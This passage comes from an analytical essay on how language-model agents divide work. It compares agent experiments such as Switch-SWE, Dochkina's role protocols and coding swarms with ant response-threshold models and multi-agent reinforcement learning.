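Dochkina argues that a language-model agent can go from architect to analyst "at zero switching cost", and that fixed roles impose a human limitation on agents that don't have it. This corresponds to the case in the example where an agent has no background to load. It is a fair description of Dochkina's tasks, which were self-contained exercises, but agents in a fundraising campaign have unfinished work to come back to.

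In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents return to such work. They gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks, each in several stages. In one session, the agent went through the stages in a row. In a matched session, it also worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same software project between stages. Each task had its own copy of the project's files, so the agent's half-finished code was still there when it returned. Even so, the agents' average solve rate was 11.5 percentage points lower when they switched between tasks. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks, and some lost track of what they had already done.

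Part of that drop may have come from the amount of work, since the sessions with switching used 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens. A specialist given an equally long session of closely related tasks might have got worse too. Some evidence suggests that the kind of work also matters. The average drop was 8.1 points when the other tasks involved files in the same folders as the main one, and 14.9 points when they didn't. But the two groups contained different main tasks, so Chang and colleagues treat this as an association.

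A specialist's history at least consists of similar work. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares models whose conversation history comes from the same task with models whose history comes from a different one, and calls the performance lost in the second case task interference. It cites 2024 research that found significant losses in text-only conversations. A long history can also reduce performance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes web agents that succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task was part of a longer history.

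Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, disagrees that context length causes the failures and attributes them to the number of steps. Nine models had to track account balances, follow a variable or edit a string over up to 32 steps. Shortening their context made their success rate fall faster as the number of steps grew. If Mittal is right, a specialist that takes as many steps as a generalist will fail about as often. Most of the models were old or small by 2026 standards, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the tasks were artificial.

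I think these results are easier to reconcile than they look.

Mittal removed the agent's own earlier work on the same problem, while the long sessions in *Switch-SWE* were full of work on other problems. An agent does worse when it loses relevant text or keeps irrelevant text.

Chang and colleagues' remedy, a plug-in that selects the current task's history and adds a short summary of progress, fits this reading. When switching between tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 47.0% of them with the plug-in and 31.5% without it, while GLM-5.3 solved 48.5% with it and 43.0% without it. With the plug-in, both models came within a percentage point of their success rates without switching. Dochkina's claim is therefore wrong for the ordinary scaffolds in this test, but a better scaffold can make it nearly true, at least for success rates.

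### Are notes as good as practice?

Agents with frozen weights can still improve with experience. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. The model did better in one continuous run, where it kept its files and past feedback, than in a series of fresh starts that took the same total time.

Experience seems to matter more than writing things down. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open when it needs them. Skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But when agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks, they scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent instead revised skills after studying records of earlier attempts. On 83 tasks from the same benchmark, the revised skills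 had a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated ones on the same base model. Rewriting instructions after trying and failing apparently gives agents some of the benefit that the nail-makers got from practice.

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini performed no better with a job title than with no role. A role helped only when it came with a procedure to follow.

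An agent's notes can help someone else, unlike a nail-maker's dexterity. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), memory built up on one user's tasks raised accuracy on another user's from 72% to 75%. Notes also don't always have to match the work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet gained 14.7 points from notes matched to its task and 14.9 from shuffled ones, though on only four tasks. Two stronger models gained almost nothing from the matched notes. *RecurSciBench* (2026) found cases where experience in one scientific domain helped in other domains without measurably helping in its own.

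A specialist may find the right note from past work more easily. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 coding tasks, each related to an earlier one. The model solved 26 without notes and 34 when it was given a summary of the right earlier task, but only 22 when it had to choose from the whole collection of summaries. An agent that has always done the same kind of work has fewer irrelevant notes to choose from, although a well-organized shared folder could offer the same benefit.

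Taking over another agent's unfinished task is also a lot of work without notes. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, stopped coding agents partway through a task and had other agents finish. New agents running on Qwen needed a median of 99 logged events when they received only the files, and 53 when they also received a summary from their predecessor. With the summary, the success rate rose less, from 46.4% to 51.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the fundraising agents keep poor or private notes, they have a reason to leave each job with whoever started it.

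### Would agents specialize because it pays?

A saving for the group doesn't by itself make any agent specialize. Becker and Murphy assume that real teams are close to efficient, which they consider a good approximation where firms compete. Natural selection can similarly favor efficient insect colonies. But a village of Minecraft agents isn't shut down for wasting tokens, and saving tokens doesn't change the agents' weights. An agent might still divide the work because it can see the waste in its context, or because its training data contains a lot of advice to do so. Designers might also keep the scaffolds whose agents happen to specialize.

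Specialization can therefore appear where it doesn't help. In the wasp study mentioned earlier, specialized foragers were less efficient than generalists and died sooner. Dividing a problem among agents can also worsen performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did better than multi-agent systems on questions that require several steps of reasoning when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

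Agents can also fail to specialize when it would help. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept trying to set up a donation page that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already building. Bernard Mandeville described a similar problem among people in 1729, in a passage that the editor of Smith's chapter quotes. He wrote that people like to imitate what they see others do, so they all do the same thing, even though they would be better off if one made bows and another built huts.

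To test whether saving effort influences agents' choices, researchers could vary how much effort it takes to load a background and keep everything else the same. Agents that specialize to save effort should stick to their strands more when the backgrounds are long and private than when they are short or shared. If agents stick to their strands equally in both cases, something else is keeping them there.

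## How do identical agents avoid choosing the same job?

Copies of one model can have trouble dividing up jobs, even when they would gain from specializing. Suppose four copies with the same prompt start a campaign that needs a page, posts, emails and a budget. If emails look most urgent to one agent, they probably look most urgent to all four.

### The odds of covering every job

In the more favorable case, four agents choose among four jobs at the same time, can't see one another, and are equally likely to pick any job. Only 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations of choices fill every job. Each job has a (3/4)⁴ chance of being left empty, so on average the agents cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7 jobs.

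If each of the four agents chooses to write emails with probability 0.7 and each of the other three jobs with probability 0.1, all four will write emails nearly a quarter of the time.

| How the four agents choose | Chance of covering all four jobs | Average jobs covered |
|---|---|---|
| At once, evenly | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| At once, with one obvious favorite | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| In turn, always taking an open job | 100% | 4 |
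| In turn, repeating a taken job one time in ten | 73% | 3.7 |

Real agents' choices can be about as lopsided as those in the second row. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running the same model, that started together to build a game. Eighteen of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Although they were choosing a branch name rather than a job, they could have picked any name.

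Turning up the randomness has a limit. Yuan and colleagues prove that if N agents draw independently from the same probabilities over K targets, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{N-1}{K}\right)$$

whatever the model, prompt or temperature. For four agents and four jobs, this is the 9.4% in the table, so even choice is the best they can do in one simultaneous pick. Spare jobs help, since with sixteen to choose from the limit rises to 67%.

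Repeating the choice also helps, provided that the agents can see who chose the same job. Suppose an agent that is alone in its job keeps it, and the others draw again from the jobs still open. If each open job is equally likely to be drawn, the four agents take about three rounds on average to end up in different jobs.

### Small differences that are enough

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the labels Leader and Follower alone did not help the two agents that kept reaching for the same ball. Labels began to help once the prompt also told each agent to work out how the whole team should divide the targets and then take the share assigned to its own label. With randomness turned off, two agents called just A0 and A1 then finished 92.7% of episodes, compared with 0.7% when they had the same instructions but no labels.

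Agents can choose different jobs without any such rule if they see different things. When Yuan and colleagues showed one of two ordinary agents the list of targets in reverse order, success rose from 40.7% to 94.7%. Each agent still tended to take whatever stood out in its own list, but the lists no longer began with the same item. However, on tasks where both agents had to pick the same target at the same time, reversing one list reduced success from 96.7% to zero.

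Carlini used much the same idea with the sixteen agents that were writing a compiler. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could claim a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the agents' compiler. The agents now ran into different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

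Identical agents sometimes stop choosing the same job without outside help. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in a ring, where each picked one of two colors and tried to differ from its neighbors. The rings had an odd number of places, so at least one pair of neighbors had to match. If all the agents start with the same color and switch at the same time, they all match again, and this can repeat forever. The agents could see their neighbors' past colors and keep private notes.

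On a scale from 0 (no better than the start) to 100 (the best arrangement throughout), GPT-4.1 Nano scored between 1 and 4, while o3 scored between 58 and 73. The o3 agents wrote themselves a rule to wait a turn before switching. That rule can't break a tie if every agent follows it at the same moment, but it worked because some agents waited while others switched, presumably by chance. In a smaller trial, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the lowest ID number switch while the others stay put. Neither idea was necessary, since a simple program that updated its color 30% of the time scored between 75 and 83.

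### Dochkina's test of taking turns

For turn order there is a much larger experiment. Dochkina carried out more than 25,000 task runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The central comparison kept the agents and tasks the same and changed what each agent knew when it took a role:

| Protocol | What an agent has to go on | Quality in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent on this task | 0.724 |
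| Coordinator | A role from one agent that plans for the whole group | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | What the others have just said they intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | Everyone's roles on previous tasks | 0.503 |

The pilot ran eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on hard planning exercises, some involving company executives with conflicting interests. A separate language model rated each solution for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, on a scale that starts at 0.25.

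Agents that announced their intentions before choosing did hardly any better than agents that chose without knowing the others' plans. Dochkina suggests this is because intentions may change before the final decision. The agents may also all change their plans in the same way, because they again decide simultaneously. If four agents announce that they will write emails and then see that they all plan to do the same job, all four may switch to posts.

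Taking turns breaks the symmetry between identical agents because each one reads a longer text than the agent before it. But later agents can also correct and extend that text, while the coordinator's team worked in parallel and had no draft to build on. Some of the gain in quality may therefore come from revision rather than roles. Showing agents the earlier role choices without the finished work would separate the two effects, but none of the four protocols does this.

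Agents working in turn again outscored those with a coordinator in later runs with sixteen agents on multi-phase planning tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 in turn and 0.767 with a coordinator, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 and 0.738, and GLM-5 scored 0.800 and 0.713. Dochkina reports no scores for the other two protocols in these runs. Quality stayed level between 64 and 256 agents, but that test used the simplest tasks, where scores of around 0.96 left little room for improvement.

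All the tasks were synthetic, and a language-model judge gave every quality score. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers and plans to have human raters check a sample.

#### Declining to take a job

When there are more agents than useful jobs, some of them should do nothing. Agents that chose in turn could decline a job. In one experiment, 60 agents contributed nothing. Dochkina writes that 38 of them withdrew voluntarily, although a figure caption in the same paper gives the voluntary share as 38%. Claude abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%.

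According to Dochkina, agents do better with fixed roles when they fall below a capability threshold, which includes the ability to judge their own usefulness. In a test with eight agents, Claude scored higher when the agents chose their own roles (0.594) than when roles were fixed (0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 versus 0.574).

Two models give little evidence of where a threshold lies, and Claude's advantage is small. GLM-5 also did better when its agents chose their own roles in turn than when a coordinator assigned the roles. So whether a model can handle free choice seems to depend partly on what its agents can see when they choose.

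### New names or new work?

Dochkina's groups of eight agents invented 5,006 role names, but these may not represent 5,006 kinds of work, since the tasks kept changing. Groups of 64 agents invented 5,010 names, only four more, so the variety seems more likely to come from the range of tasks than from the agents.

Labeling each agent's work without seeing its title would show whether the work changed as much as the title did. It would also show whether the work varies with the agent's position in the turn order, which was the same for every task. If early agents usually draft plans and late ones usually look for gaps, the group has lasting roles even though the titles change.

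Those roles would be only partly spontaneous. The fixed order doesn't designate a planner, but it is a difference between the agents that Dochkina assigned. Shuffling the order between tasks would show whether the work stays with the agent or with the position in the order.

By Dochkina's measure, roles in the free-form runs had almost no stability from one task to the next. Dochkina attributes this to how easily agents switch roles, but the agents also had little to help them keep a role. Under the sequential protocol, as Dochkina describes it, an agent sees the earlier work on the current task but nothing about its own past roles.

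Stable roles appeared only in a different set of runs, where agents built up skill profiles and the system assigned them the kinds of subtasks they had been good at. This design favored lasting roles. Stability in those runs rose from 0.750 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64.

Even those figures are doubtful. For the same two group sizes, the paper elsewhere reports that 75% and 91% of roles were unique. Three different roles among 4 agents would give exactly 0.750, and 58 among 64 would give 0.906. If the two sets of figures are the same measurement under different names, they show how varied the roles were within a task, not whether any agent kept its role.

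### What do agents need to see of one another?

Coding teams provide a more direct test of whether agents benefit from seeing what their peers are doing. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, two agents shared a task list and a log of findings. They finished ten long tasks faster than a single agent did, 1.54 times as fast with GPT-6-Astra and 2.02 times as fast with Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers hid who owned which task and which agents were still running, the pairs were slower than a single agent, at 0.87 times its speed with GPT-6-Astra and 0.82 times with Claude Opus 5.5. The agents tended to claim overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it.

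In one log, two agents in a group of four had independently begun to adjust the same five measurements of an optical device. One of them read the other's claim, stopped its own search and went back to refining the device's material. Seeing the claim ended the duplication, but it didn't settle which agent would do that kind of work from then on.

Communication alone isn't enough. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same program. Letting the agents message each other reduced clashing edits for most models but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn clashed in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Agents rarely divided the roles without being prompted, but in the cases where this succeeded, both explicitly confirmed the split. Agents often carried on as if they had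 never read a partner's plan.

Communication mattered more in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), where some tasks required teammates to act in the same step or hand work over quickly. For both models, removing communication reduced coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did, while general progress changed little. Agents can often avoid each other's edits without messages, but they need messages to coordinate their timing.

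Anthropic found that agents sharing a forum sometimes chose the same job and sometimes specialized. In one experiment, the agents had to work together and each create something impressive, and over half built either a program for rendering light or a compiler that can compile itself. In another, 45 agents with identical prompts looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and came to specialize in particular kinds of search, which is close to what the strong claim requires. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many agents specialized or for how long, and because the forum was there throughout, it is unclear how much it contributed.

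#### The coding swarm that slowed down

Cursor's group of twenty coding agents slowed to the pace of two or three. The agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file that showed what everyone was doing. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the group as a flat swarm that collapsed to "2–3 effective agents", which makes it sound as if a few agents did everything while the rest did nothing.

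In Lin's original account, only one agent at a time could hold the lock on the file, and the group spent most of its time waiting for it. This delay doesn't show that the agents were bad at choosing different tasks.

Cursor then removed the locks and let agents read the file freely, rejecting a change only if another agent had updated the file in the meantime. The new system was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the hard problems. A list of claims can stop two agents from taking the same task, but it can't stop twenty agents from all preferring easy ones, and these agents had all ended up doing the same kind of work.

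Cursor addressed this by assigning roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided whether to continue. Lin credits the change with solving most of the coordination problems, but gives no count of who did what before and after. Carlini's compiler project also had specialists, including one agent that merged duplicate code and another that wrote documentation, but only because Carlini assigned those jobs. Agents without assigned jobs mostly picked up the "next most obvious" problem.

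## How much specialization would simple response thresholds produce?

In an ant colony, some workers mostly forage while others mostly look after the young, even though the colony has no manager and ants can't discuss a plan. Biologists' simplest explanation is that every ant responds to work that needs doing, but some respond sooner than others. If such a simple rule can produce lasting roles, then lasting roles among language-model agents are poor evidence that the agents negotiated or planned anything.

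### Workers that differ from the start

A response threshold is the level of unmet need at which an individual becomes likely to take up a task. For ants the need might be hungry larvae, and for fundraising agents it might be unanswered emails. In the fixed-threshold model, which dates from 1996, a free worker that comes across a task takes it up with probability

$$P = \frac{s^n}{s^n + \theta^n}$$

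where s is the unmet need, θ is the worker's threshold, and n controls how abruptly the chance rises around the threshold. When the need equals the threshold, the chance is 50%. The need grows at a constant rate δ and falls as individuals work:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \delta - \alpha\,\frac{k_t}{N}$$

Here k of the N workers are doing the task, and α is their efficiency. Workers stop at random and can then choose again.

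With n = 2, two workers with thresholds of 1 and 3 have a 0.80 and 0.31 chance of starting work when the need is 2. If the more responsive worker brings the need down to 1, the chances fall to 0.50 and 0.10, and that worker goes from being 2.6 times as likely as the other to act to five times as likely. Its work has made the other worker less likely to join in, although neither pays attention to the other.

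Adding a second task with the thresholds reversed gives each worker a preferred task. If both tasks have the same unmet need and workers encounter them equally often, we can calculate how much specialization the model produces. The last column shows this as the mutual-information index I/H(T) from earlier, which is 0 for generalists and 1 for perfect specialists.

| Unmet need | Chance of starting the preferred task | Chance of starting the other task | Work spent on the preferred task | Index |
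|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 72% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 52% | 0.00 |

Workers specialize most when the group keeps up with its work, and they stop specializing when the backlog is large. With these thresholds, a worker never devotes more than 90% of its effort to its preferred task.

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) showed that the threshold model could account for E. O. Wilson's experiments, in which large ants took up the small ants' work once small ants became scarce. But the model doesn't explain where the thresholds come from. Among language-model agents, differences in persona prompt, base model or memory file could make one agent quicker to answer emails than another. If all the agents share one language model and one prompt, and nothing changes their thresholds, the threshold model predicts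 no lasting roles beyond what chance produces.

### Identical workers that grow apart

Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let the thresholds move. A worker's threshold for a task falls at rate ξ while it does the task and rises at rate φ while it doesn't. A worker that spends a fraction x of its time on the task therefore becomes more responsive only if

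$$x > \frac{\varphi}{\xi + \varphi}$$

In their main example, ξ is 10 and φ is 1, so the break-even point is about 9% of a worker's time. Five workers start with the same threshold for both of two tasks. Small random differences in their conditions lead some of them to do slightly more of one task. Doing that task lowers their threshold for it, so they do it more often. Three workers end up specializing in one task and two in the other. Because the two tasks need the same total amount of work, each of the three spends about 55% of their time on their task, and each of the two spends about 80%.

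This happens only for some pairs of rates. In simulations with 100 workers where the two rates always added up to 11, every worker became a specialist when the forgetting rate was below 0.4, and none did when it was above 2.

Specialization also depends on group size. In *Emergent Polyethism as a Consequence of Increased Colony Size in Insect Societies* (2002), Gautrais, Theraulaz and colleagues increased the work in proportion to the number of workers. When the work required half of the colony's capacity, specialists appeared only in colonies of more than about 30 workers. When it required a fifth, nearly all workers remained generalists at almost any colony size. In a small colony, one task can stay more urgent than the other for a long time, which draws specialists away from their usual task until they lose their preference for it.

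Five workers could specialize in one study, while 30 were barely enough in the other. Much of this difference comes from the learning and forgetting rates. Gautrais and colleagues set learning to 4 and forgetting to 3.5 in their two-task simulations, so a worker had to spend 47% of its time on a task to keep its threshold from rising. Four fundraising agents might therefore specialize or not, depending on how strongly past work affects their next choice. Their notes could make past work matter in this way, but we can't infer the agents' rates from an ant simulation.

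### What real ants do

The clonal raider ant is well suited to testing these models. It has no queens, and its workers reproduce asexually, so researchers can assemble colonies of ants with the same genes and age. *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (Ulrich, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment with colonies of 1 to 16 such ants. The researchers marked the ants with paint and tracked them with software, for 45 days according to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*. Division of labor appeared in colonies of as few as six, and ants in larger colonies were more specialized. Larger colonies almost never left their larvae unattended, while small ones often did.

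The team expected to need social interactions between the ants to explain this. Two theorists set out to build a model that included those interactions, using the fixed-threshold model as a baseline, but the baseline easily reproduced the results by itself. Researchers who watch language-model agents divide their work could also wrongly assume that social interactions are needed to explain it, especially since agents produce so much conversation that looks like an explanation.

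A newer experiment, reported in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), looked at a single task, defending the colony. The researchers put a dead ant of another species into 36 colonies of four or eight near-identical workers, three times each at hourly intervals, and scored how readily each worker stung the intruder on meeting it. In one trial, one ant met the intruder 14 times and never stung, while another tried to sting in 13 of 18 encounters. In the colonies of eight, ants' ranks correlated at 0.28 between the first and second trials and 0.46 between the second and third. In the colonies of four, the correlations were 0.17, which could be chance, and 0.41. These correlations are modest and cover only a few hours, but the scores are close to a direct measurement of thresholds, because every ant faced the same kind of stimulus and the scoring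 corrects for how often it did so.

#### Mixed colonies

The model did worse when researchers mixed different kinds of ant. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) tracked 120 colonies and used how far each ant roamed from the nest as a sign of foraging. In mixed colonies, half the ants differed from the others in genes, age or body type. If the two kinds differed only in their thresholds, the model predicts that they would behave more differently together than apart, that mixed colonies would have more division of labor, and that all colonies would forage the same amount on average.

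All three predictions failed in at least some experiments. Colonies of one genotype roamed more than colonies of the other. Mixing genotypes made the ants behave more alike, mixing ages had no detectable effect, and only mixing body types made their behavior diverge as predicted.

Ulrich and colleagues reproduced all of these patterns once they also let ants differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much care they demanded. Efficient ants work more in a mixed colony than in a colony of only efficient ants, because their less efficient nestmates leave more work undone. Similarly, in the AI Village's first charity campaign, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures with the donation page may have left that job to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, regardless of the two agents' preferences.

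#### Removing the specialists

Theraulaz and colleagues proposed testing whether thresholds are fixed or reinforced by removing the specialists and returning them later. In their simulation with reinforced thresholds, the remaining 50 of 100 workers began to take over the task after 1,700 time units. If the specialists were away for more than 3,700 time units, their replacements tended to keep the task after the specialists returned. With fixed thresholds, the original specialists would resume it.

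Tanaka, Hojo and Shimoji (2022), in *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance*, tried this with a Japanese ant by separating foragers from nurses for seven days. Of 391 foragers, 105 became nurses, while 37 of 490 nurses became foragers. After the researchers reunited the groups, about half of the new nurses kept nursing and 1% went back to foraging. Of the new foragers, 78% returned to nursing and 3% kept foraging. Experience seems to have had a lasting effect only on the foragers that became nurses. Even that is a little uncertain, because the foragers that switched were mostly those that had foraged least to begin with. But fixed thresholds would still predict that these ants stop nursing once the original nurses are back.

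In another ant species, the remaining workers did not take over when the ants that carried the young were removed. In *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024) built a nest whose warm spot moved from one end to the other twice a day, so that workers had to carry the young after it. Each day for ten days, they removed the ants that had done the carrying. By the tenth day, all six colonies treated this way had had at least one observation session in which no ant carried anything. When the researchers returned the carriers, transport resumed at once, and about 92% of the ants carrying young had done so before.

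On average, McGregor and colleagues had removed 37% of the workers by the time carrying stopped. In the control colonies, 36% of the workers carried young at least once during the experiment. The removals therefore seem to have taken out the ants that would have carried young anyway, and no others took over when the need went unmet. Defenders of the model could reply that the need was never very great, since the cool end of the nest stayed at 23 °C, only four degrees below the preferred temperature. That may be right, but unless someone measures the thresholds separately, defenders can always suppose that they were higher than the need, and removal tests can't refute the model.

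### A baseline for language-model agents

No one appears to have fitted a response-threshold model to language-model agents. The closest work, *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), draws on insect swarms to train a single decision rule that every agent follows. Each agent sees only its own information and its neighbors' messages, along with signs of how new, well supported or disputed each message is. In groups of 64 that had to combine privately held information, agents with this rule succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for simpler schemes. But the agents have no individual thresholds, and the comparison measures success, not which agents did which tasks. Zou and colleagues also prove that such agents can't choose one agent for a job unless something breaks the symmetry between them.

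Fitting thresholds should be easier for agents than for ants, because researchers can save an agent's state and test many copies of it. They could build the baseline like this:

1. Choose a countable need, such as unanswered emails, and record how much of it each agent could see.
2. Put copies of each agent, alone, in front of backlogs of different sizes and count how often they start on the task.
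3. Measure how quickly each agent reduces the backlog and how long it works before it stops.
4. Give some copies a spell of work on the task, then repeat the second step to see whether their thresholds have moved.
5. Simulate the group several thousand times with these values and compare its specialization index with the real group's.

Suppose an agent starts answering emails half the time when five are waiting. Its threshold is 5, and with n = 2 it should start 80% of the time when ten are waiting and 14% when two are. If it starts half the time whatever the number, thresholds are the wrong model for that agent. It may respond to something else, such as the inbox's position in its list of tools. Yuan and colleagues' agents chose different targets when the order of a list changed.

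*Ants in a Labyrinth* (Richardson, Christensen and colleagues, 2011) points out that the usual threshold models assume that workers and needs are thoroughly mixed. Language-model agents may not meet this assumption. For example, an agent with the only login to an inbox may be the only one that knows it is full, which is why recording what each agent could see matters.

Researchers should also estimate the model's parameters before they look at how the group divides its labor. By varying efficiency and thresholds, Ulrich and colleagues could make two kinds of simulated ant become more alike, become less alike or stay as they were. A model this flexible will match almost any group if researchers tune it after seeing the division of labor.

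This comparison is stricter than the shuffling test, which only rules out luck. If a group scores higher than the simulated ones, it is more specialized than its members' separate inclinations and the visible work would make it. If it scores the same, its roles may still come from prompts, base models or memory, since all three can affect the thresholds.

### What would go beyond the baseline?

The total score is not the only thing to compare. The models also predict what should happen when something changes:

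| Change | Fixed thresholds | Reinforced thresholds | Beyond both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist leaves | Another agent steps in after the need has grown | The same, and the replacement becomes more responsive | Another agent takes over before there is any backlog |
| The specialist returns | It gets the job back | After a long absence, the replacement tends to keep it | The two agree on who will continue |
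| The group and its work both grow | Roles become sharper | Specialists appear above a critical size | Agents set up a new role before its work arrives |
| The work suddenly piles up | Roles blur | Roles blur and may change if the surge lasts | Agents decide beforehand who will help |

With thresholds of 1 and 3, for example, the second agent has only a 10% chance of stepping in when the need is 1, and the need has to triple before that chance reaches 50%. An agent that starts watching an empty inbox as soon as it reads that its colleague is offline isn't behaving this way.

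If the group grows but the campaign stays the same size, the prediction is less clear. In the reinforced model, having more workers tends to increase specialization, but having less work per worker tends to reduce it.

Simple response thresholds could explain some behavior that looks social. At the AI Village's June 2026 event, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid two spam posts that nobody was dealing with. An agent that noticed the posts and was quick to act on spam would have done the same without knowing its colleagues' roles. Thresholds can also explain handoffs because, as Gautrais and colleagues note, the output of one task can be the stimulus for the next. If one agent finishes a list of donors and another then starts writing to them, the second agent may have responded only to the finished list.

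A better candidate for evidence against a threshold model, from the same event, is the agents' agreement that Claude Opus 4.8 would be the first to handle any bugs, made before any bugs had appeared. It would also be good evidence if two agents traded emails for posts while both backlogs stayed the same. In either case the agents would have to follow through, because a threshold model doesn't cover announcements that change no one's work.

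Project Sid's ablation may also be evidence of specialization beyond what simple response thresholds would produce. When the ablation hid neighbors' intentions from the villagers, their roles became less varied and stopped lasting. If villagers were simply responding to shortages of food or wood, this should have made little difference as long as they could still see the shortages. But a Minecraft villager may learn that the village is short of food mainly by hearing someone say so, in which case the ablation hid the shortages too.

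Researchers could test whether an agent responds only to the backlog or also to other agents' claims by showing copies of it the same ten unanswered emails, with and without a note that agent 1 has claimed them. In the threshold models, only the backlog matters, so the note should make no difference. If the agent starts on the emails 80% of the time without the note and 20% of the time with it, it is responding to agent 1's claim as well as to the backlog.

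## What does multi-agent reinforcement learning show about how roles arise?

In the reinforced threshold model, each time an ant does a task, it becomes more ready to do it again, whether or not the work helped the colony. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent receives a numerical reward after it acts, and the training program adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. When several agents learn at the same time, the best choice for each depends on what the others have learned, which can lead them to take on different roles.

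### How reward pushes agents apart

Much of this research uses Cleanup, a simple video game that *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) describes as a public goods dilemma. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if agents keep the river clean enough. Cleaning earns no reward, so once one agent cleans, another earns more by eating apples than by cleaning too.

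Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an even simpler game. Two agents each choose one of two actions, and the team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they don't. Call the actions cleaning and harvesting. If agent 1 cleans with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, the team's expected reward is

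$$R = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Raising q changes the reward at a rate of 1 − 2p. When p and q are both 0.5, neither agent gains by changing. But if p drifts up to 0.6 by chance, the rate for agent 2 becomes −0.2, so training makes agent 2 clean less. Agent 1 then gains by cleaning more, and this continues until one agent always cleans and the other always harvests. Fu and colleagues prove that agents with separate parameters can learn this solution. Which agent becomes the cleaner depends on the initial chance drift.

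Both agents receive the team's reward in that game. In ordinary Cleanup, agents keep the reward from their own apples, so a cleaner has little reason to keep cleaning. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) started one agent in the river and the other near the apples, but the agents divided the work only when they could transfer reward to each other. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) compared four training methods that allow such transfers. Agents trained with two of the methods shared little reward and hardly cleaned, while with the other two, one agent became a steady cleaner and the other kept giving it reward.

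The way agents share reward can also change how many take each role. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, trained six agents in Cleanup. When all six shared their reward equally, four cleaned and two picked apples. When each agent's own apples made up 20% of its reward and the group's average the other 80%, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward was 33% higher. Radke and colleagues suspect that under full sharing, agents struggle to learn which of their actions earned the reward. The role counts come from a single trial, which they selected as typical of the eight they ran.

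### What if the agents share their weights?

Researchers often train a single network to control every agent, because it can learn from all their experience. In Fu and colleagues' game, this forces p and q to be equal, so the team's expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is never above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues proved the same limit for two agents drawing independently from the same probabilities over two targets. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the loss from sharing parameters grows exponentially with the number of agents.

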